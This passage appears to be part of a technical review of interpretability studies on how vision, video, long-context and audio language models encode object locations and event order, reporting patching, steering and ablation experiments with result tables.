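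In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested more directly whether models use the positions they encode. They asked ten vision-language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which quarter of an image contained an object, and gave four lettered options. At each layer, they averaged the states of the object's word for each quarter, then added five times the difference between two of these averages to the word's state. If the model uses the encoded position, this edit should move its answer from the actual quarter to the one the researchers chose.

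The table shows how much more often the edit produced the chosen answer than a random direction of the same length did. In the first three columns, the prompt asked for only a letter. One control used a perpendicular spatial direction, and another added the original edit's direction to a word that didn't name the object. The last column shows results for the original edit after the prompt "Let's think step by step".

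| Model | Right direction | Perpendicular direction | Wrong word | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 points | 3.1 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 points | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 points | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 16.8 points | 1.8 | −0.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 points | 2.6 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8.1 points | −1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

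The controls show that the effect depends on both the direction and the word, but even the right combination changed only a minority of answers. It changed almost none in the earliest layers. Wang and Xu take this to mean that a location is present well before it can influence the answer. But the visual tokens still hold the object's real location at that depth, so later layers could write that location to the object's word again and cancel the edit. That would also fit Kang and colleagues' finding that patches on object words worked only in a narrow band of middle layers.

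The step-by-step prompt reduced the effect to 0.6 points or less in eight of the ten models. The information may still have been present. In InternVL3-8B, the edit still raised the logit of the chosen letter by 0.42, compared with 1.85 when the prompt asked for only a letter. The measurement is also awkward because it compares the four letters at a point where the model would normally begin an explanation.

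Wang and Xu therefore also let three models write out their reasoning and applied the edit just before the answer letter. Editing layer 16 raised the logit of the letter the edit targeted by 0.31 to 0.54. LLaVA changed its preferred answer 12.5 percentage points more often than with an edit in a random direction, but for the other two models the difference was only 1.1 and −0.5 points. Wang and Xu then made the edit before the reasoning began and checked the final written answer. LLaVA gave the targeted answer 11.7 points more often than with a random edit, and InternVL3-14B and Gemma 3 12B did so 6 to 7 points more often. The location therefore influences the answer after step-by-step reasoning in InternVL3-14B and Gemma 3 12B too, although the first test showed little or no effect on their preferred answers.

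The immediate effect returned in all ten models when they were asked to look at the image and describe where the object was. Wang and Xu credit the visual wording, but both of their visual prompts also ended by asking for only the letter, and the step-by-step prompt did not. That instruction could account for much of the difference. A step-by-step prompt with the same ending would test this.

They also looked for attention heads that suppress the effect. Removing one head from InternVL3-8B raised the share of answers that the edit changed under the step-by-step prompt by 6.3 points. But the edit already had a 9.5-point effect before they removed the head, whereas the main experiment had found no effect with the same model, layer and strength. The head is only a tentative candidate until someone explains that discrepancy.

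Janus-Pro-7B shows the opposite mismatch. With a visual prompt, the edit changed the model's immediate preference among the letters by 40.3 points, the largest effect of any edit to an object's word in the study. When the model wrote out its answer in full, the same kind of edit in layer 16 did not reduce its accuracy.

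## Earlier and later in long texts, video and sound

To determine which of two events came first, a model has to locate both and compare their positions, much as it does with left and right. Researchers have studied this comparison for passages in a novel, moments in a video and sounds in a recording.

### Two passages from a novel

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) the full text of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, about 93,000 tokens. They then repeated two 50-word passages in the prompt and asked which had come first. They also asked the same kind of question to 97 people who had finished the book within the previous 30 days. Both people and models were close to chance when the passages were near each other, and improved as the distance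 grew. The models got at least 70% right when the passages were far apart.

The models didn't depend on the plot for clues to the order. Their accuracy barely changed when Pink and colleagues shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences. This result also makes it unlikely that the models were recalling the book from their training data.

The researchers then looked for order information in each attention head's value vectors during the first reading and in its output when a passage reappeared in the question. For each head, they ran PCA on passages from a text of 60,000 random nouns and kept the direction along which the vectors varied most. They checked whether passages from a parliamentary transcript and the shuffled novels fell in the right order along this direction.

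One head in each model, in layer 8 of the smaller and layer 14 of the larger, stood out because its direction ordered the passages well both in the values from the first reading and in the output at the question. At the repeated passages, the smaller model's head placed 64% of its attention on the same passages in the novel, and the larger model's head placed 39%. Each head apparently finds a passage's first occurrence and retrieves a rough signal of when it came.

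The signal doesn't seem to come directly from RoPE. With RoPE switched off, the smaller model's head carried even more order information for random tokens, along a similar direction (a cosine of 0.69). An untrained model carried little order information. The causal mask was still in place, so it may be one source.

### Removing and amplifying the time direction

Pink and colleagues tested the direction by changing its strength. If $o$ is the head's output and $w$ the direction, with length one, the new output is

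$$\tilde{o} = o + (\alpha - 1)(o\cdot w)\,w .$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the direction, and values above 1 amplify it. The researchers scaled the direction only at the repeated passages, so the model's processing of the novel did not change.

Removing the direction lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance on average. Repeating the removal for every head in the 8B model, using each head's own main direction, showed that only this head was necessary for high accuracy. The 70B test covered 180 of the 5,120 heads, so others may matter too.

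Amplifying the direction by a factor of 1.75 raised the 8B model's accuracy by up to 9%. If two passages have coordinates of 2 and 3 along that direction, amplification moves them to 3.5 and 5.25. This widens the gap from 1 to 1.75, which should make the comparison less vulnerable to noise.

In the 70B model, removing the main directions of some other heads improved performance. Pink and colleagues take this as a sign of interference between heads. However, a head's main direction may be unrelated to time, so the harmful signal could be something else.

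Removing this direction is an ablation, and it shows that the model needs the direction to order the passages. It doesn't show that lowering a passage's coordinate would make the model place it earlier. A patch that swapped the two passages' coordinates would test this, because the answer should reverse if the coordinates set the order.

Smaller experiments suggest that the mechanism is not unique to Llama. With texts of 8,000 tokens, removing the top head's output lowered accuracy from 60% to 50% in Mistral-7B and from 65% to 60% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B to put four passages in order and measured the rank correlation between its answers and the true order, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the head, the correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.11 for a 25,000-word text, but only from 0.63 to 0.54 for a 500-word text. The model may also use other heads for short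 texts.

### Temporal IDs in video

For video, Kang and colleagues used both a patch and an added direction. They ran LLaVA-Video on a video and on a copy with its frames reversed, then patched states from the reversed run into the original run. Patching the object words worked in the middle layers, as it had for their spatial IDs in images, but the results were noisier.

A temporal ID was then computed for each frame of synthetic eight-frame videos, in the same way as the spatial ID for each cell of a grid. In real videos, adding a late frame's ID to an object word pushed the answer towards "after", and adding an early frame's ID pushed it towards "before". In a small test with three locations and eight frames, the directions for time and space were well separated.

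The patch indicates that the object words carry information from the video that affects the answer. Adding the direction shows that an averaged time signal is enough to shift the answer, but not that the model normally relies on that signal alone.

The IDs for the last frames tended to lie far from the rest in all three models. Kang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because many questions about videos can be answered from the last frame. The causal mask is another possible reason, since the last frame's tokens can take in information from all the earlier frames.

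### Frame order and position indices

A video model can get the order of frames from the position indices that RoPE uses or, if it has a causal mask, from the order in which the frames' tokens arrive. In *Causality Matters*, Shi, Long and colleagues (2025) compared the two in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Reversing only the indices lowered the probability of the right answer by less than 2 percentage points, while reversing the frames but keeping each frame's original index lowered it by up to 15.

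Shi and colleagues also blocked attention between chosen tokens, a form of ablation. Blocking attention between frames hurt performance most around layer 10, while blocking attention from the question to the frames hurt it most around layer 15. When the question could attend only to the last of the four frames, performance typically dropped by less than 2 points. They conclude that information about order builds up from frame to frame through causal attention.

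In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) found a model that behaves differently. The table shows results for questions about the direction of motion, where guessing would score 25%. The frames ran backwards in all three columns of results, but their indices matched the new order only in the first. In the other two, the frames kept their original indices.

| Model | Reversed event, indices match | Reversed event, indices conflict | Forward event, indices conflict |
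|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 63% | 61% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 79% | 65% | 5% |
| Molmo2 4B | 65% | 5% | 62% |
| Molmo2 8B | 60% | 8% | 67% |

Qwen3-VL mostly followed the sequence of frames, while Molmo2 followed the indices. Molmo2's design largely explains its result. Its visual tokens can attend to one another in both directions, so no causal mask among them registers the order in which they arrive. If each frame keeps its index, reversing the frames changes little except which written timestamp precedes each frame.

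But a causal mask doesn't guarantee the opposite behaviour. PerceptionLM has one, yet when the two sources conflicted on questions about changes, for example in colour, it gave the answer for the forward event in about 71% of cases.

### Restoring states from the ordered frames

Rahman also used activation patching to find where shuffled frames cause errors. The original run had the frames in order, and the counterfactual run had them shuffled. Rahman copied the original run's states into the counterfactual run at the visual tokens and recorded the resulting answers.

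The patch did not change the text tokens or the position indices, since RoPE applies the indices only inside attention. But frame content and position are fully separate only at the input, because the states in later layers also contain the results of attention that used the indices.

Rahman patched layer 0 alone, layers 0 to 2, the earlier half of the layers, the later half, or all of them. The table shows accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about short videos. For the last column, Rahman gave each shuffled frame its original index instead of patching.

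| Model | Ordered frames | Shuffled frames | Layer 0 restored | Later half restored | Indices corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2 4B | 72.8% | 54.5% | 72.8% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| Molmo2 8B | 73.0% | 54.5% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Molmo2 O-7B | 71.8% | 54.7% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 70.3% | 56.8% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.3% | 69.5% | 61.9% |
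| PerceptionLM 1B | 63.2% | 52.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% | 55.6% |
| PerceptionLM 3B | 67.4% | 52.7% | 67.4% | 53.1% | 55.9% |

Full recovery at layer 0 is expected, because restoring every visual token there gives the language model the ordered video again. In Qwen3-VL, full recovery required restoring the tokens at layers 0 to 2, because the model adds more image features in those layers, and in the counterfactual run these features came from shuffled frames.

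Restoring the later half of the layers is more informative. It recovered about 80% of the loss in Molmo2 4B and 8B, but only 3% in PerceptionLM 3B. By the middle layers of PerceptionLM 3B, the question's tokens had probably already received most of the information they needed from the shuffled frames.

Rahman kept the frames in order but reversed the position indices, which lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 5 to 6 points. Restoring the exact original states at the input to layer 3, while leaving the indices reversed in later layers, recovered almost none of the loss. The reversed indices must therefore reduce accuracy by affecting the computation from layer 3 onwards.

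Results from linear probes fit this account. In Qwen3-VL 4B, a probe identified a frame's place in the video 27% of the time at the input to layer 3 and 84% by layer 20. With reversed indices, its accuracy never rose. But the probe was trained on runs with normal indices, so the model may still have represented the order in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

### How much of a video benchmark is about order

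Many TempCompass questions can be answered without knowing the order of the frames. Molmo2 4B scored 73% with the full video, 55% with shuffled frames and 51% with a single frame. On questions about speed, having several frames raised scores by 11 points in both Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL, but shuffling the frames lowered them by only 5 points and 1 point, respectively. On questions about which action was taking place, the models scored about 50% with blank frames, compared with 29% for guessing.

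Even when order matters, the score doesn't show how a model determines it. Shuffling lowered the scores of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL by similar amounts, 17 and 15 points on average, although one model gets the order from the indices and the other from the frames. Activation patching can't show which source a model uses either, because the states it copies don't include the indices. Rahman's evidence for the difference comes from changing the inputs.

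When a construction video was played backwards so that it showed a demolition, models tended to label it as construction. In six of the seven models, 59 to 75% of the errors on such reversed clips described the event in the original video, compared with about 37% if the errors were random. A wrong answer can therefore reflect a bias toward the usual order of events.

### Two sounds in a recording

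Primus and Widmer (2026), in *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models*, looked for temporal IDs in AF-Next, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, three models that take sound and text. They first made pairs of ten-second recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders, and asked the models whether one sound came before or after the other. They then patched the original run with states copied from the counterfactual run, in which the order of the sounds was reversed.

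Patching the audio tokens had a strong effect in early layers. In middle layers, patching only the names of the sounds in the question shifted the answer substantially, and in late layers, patching the last token had the largest effect of any single token. Patching the words "before" and "after" in the question had almost no effect. Information about the order of the sounds thus follows much the same route as information about object locations in images.

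To extract the temporal IDs, Primus and Widmer used 30-second recordings with one sound each and asked whether that sound was present. They grouped the recordings by the time of the sound's midpoint, in bins of 2.5 seconds. The ID for bin $B_k$ is

$$\tau_k = \mathbb{E}\big[h_q - \mu_c \mid t_q \in B_k\big],$$

where $h_q$ is the state of the sound's name, $\mu_c$ is the average state for that kind of sound, and $t_q$ is the midpoint. Two principal components accounted for 84 to 87% of the variation between bins. Along them, the IDs formed a curve from early to late.

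The curve follows a sound's relative place in the recording better than its time in seconds. In natural recordings of 15 to 30 seconds, relative place explained 43 to 53% of the variation along the two components, and absolute time explained 19 to 31%. The model can represent relative place because the question comes after the whole recording, so its representation of the sound's name can reflect the recording's total length. In Zhou's lists of facts, by contrast, the addresses depended on the count from the start.

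### From before and after to seconds

Primus and Widmer then added directions from the curve to the name of a sound in natural recordings. For a sound at relative time $r$, the direction was

$$d = \frac{\tau_{target} - \tau(r)}{\lVert \tau_1 - \tau_K \rVert},$$

where $\tau_{target}$ is the first ID, $\tau_1$, to make the sound seem earlier, or the last, $\tau_K$, to make it seem later. They scaled this direction to the size of the states they were editing.

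Steering towards the end made "after" more likely, and steering towards the beginning made "before" more likely. When a model's original answer opposed the steering, steering reversed the answer in 82% of cases for AF-Next, 84% for MOSS-Audio and 71% for Qwen3-Omni. Answers that already agreed with the steering almost always stayed the same.

An edit that just disrupted the model would be unlikely to work in both directions. But this edit could make the word "after" more likely without making the sound seem later. Applying it to the other sound in the question would show which is happening, because if that sound seems later, the right answer becomes "before".

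The sound's name carries only approximate information about when the sound occurs. Even a nonlinear probe on the name missed the sound's midpoint by 3.5 to 4 seconds on average, compared with about 7 seconds for always guessing the middle of a 30-second recording.

When the researchers asked the models for the second at which a sound began, steering didn't shift the answers consistently. In AF-Next and MOSS-Audio, steering towards the end had little effect, while steering towards the beginning sometimes moved late answers a long way. Qwen3-Omni's answers moved in both directions, but less. AF-Next was a poor test because it answered "0 seconds" 56% of the time even without steering.

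MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni were off by only about 2 seconds when they gave a starting time themselves. Primus and Widmer conclude that exact timing depends on a separate mechanism. The failed steering is consistent with that, but it doesn't locate such a mechanism. Patching between recordings that differ only in when a sound starts could help find it.

Audio models may make some timing errors because they attend to the wrong parts of a recording. In *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) asked audio models which of four sounds started first, ended last or lasted longest. Three of the four models scored 50 to 60% from the audio alone. In two of those three, the researchers rescaled the last token's attention scores for the audio tokens, to concentrate attention on fewer of them or spread it more evenly. This corrected more errors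 than increasing attention to the audio as a whole.

Applying the rescaling at one layer raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%. Sharper attention helped one model and flatter attention helped the other. The gain was measured at the layer that worked best in each model, so it may be smaller on new questions. This intervention shows that the spread of attention contributes to the errors, but it doesn't identify a time signal the way a patch or an added direction can.
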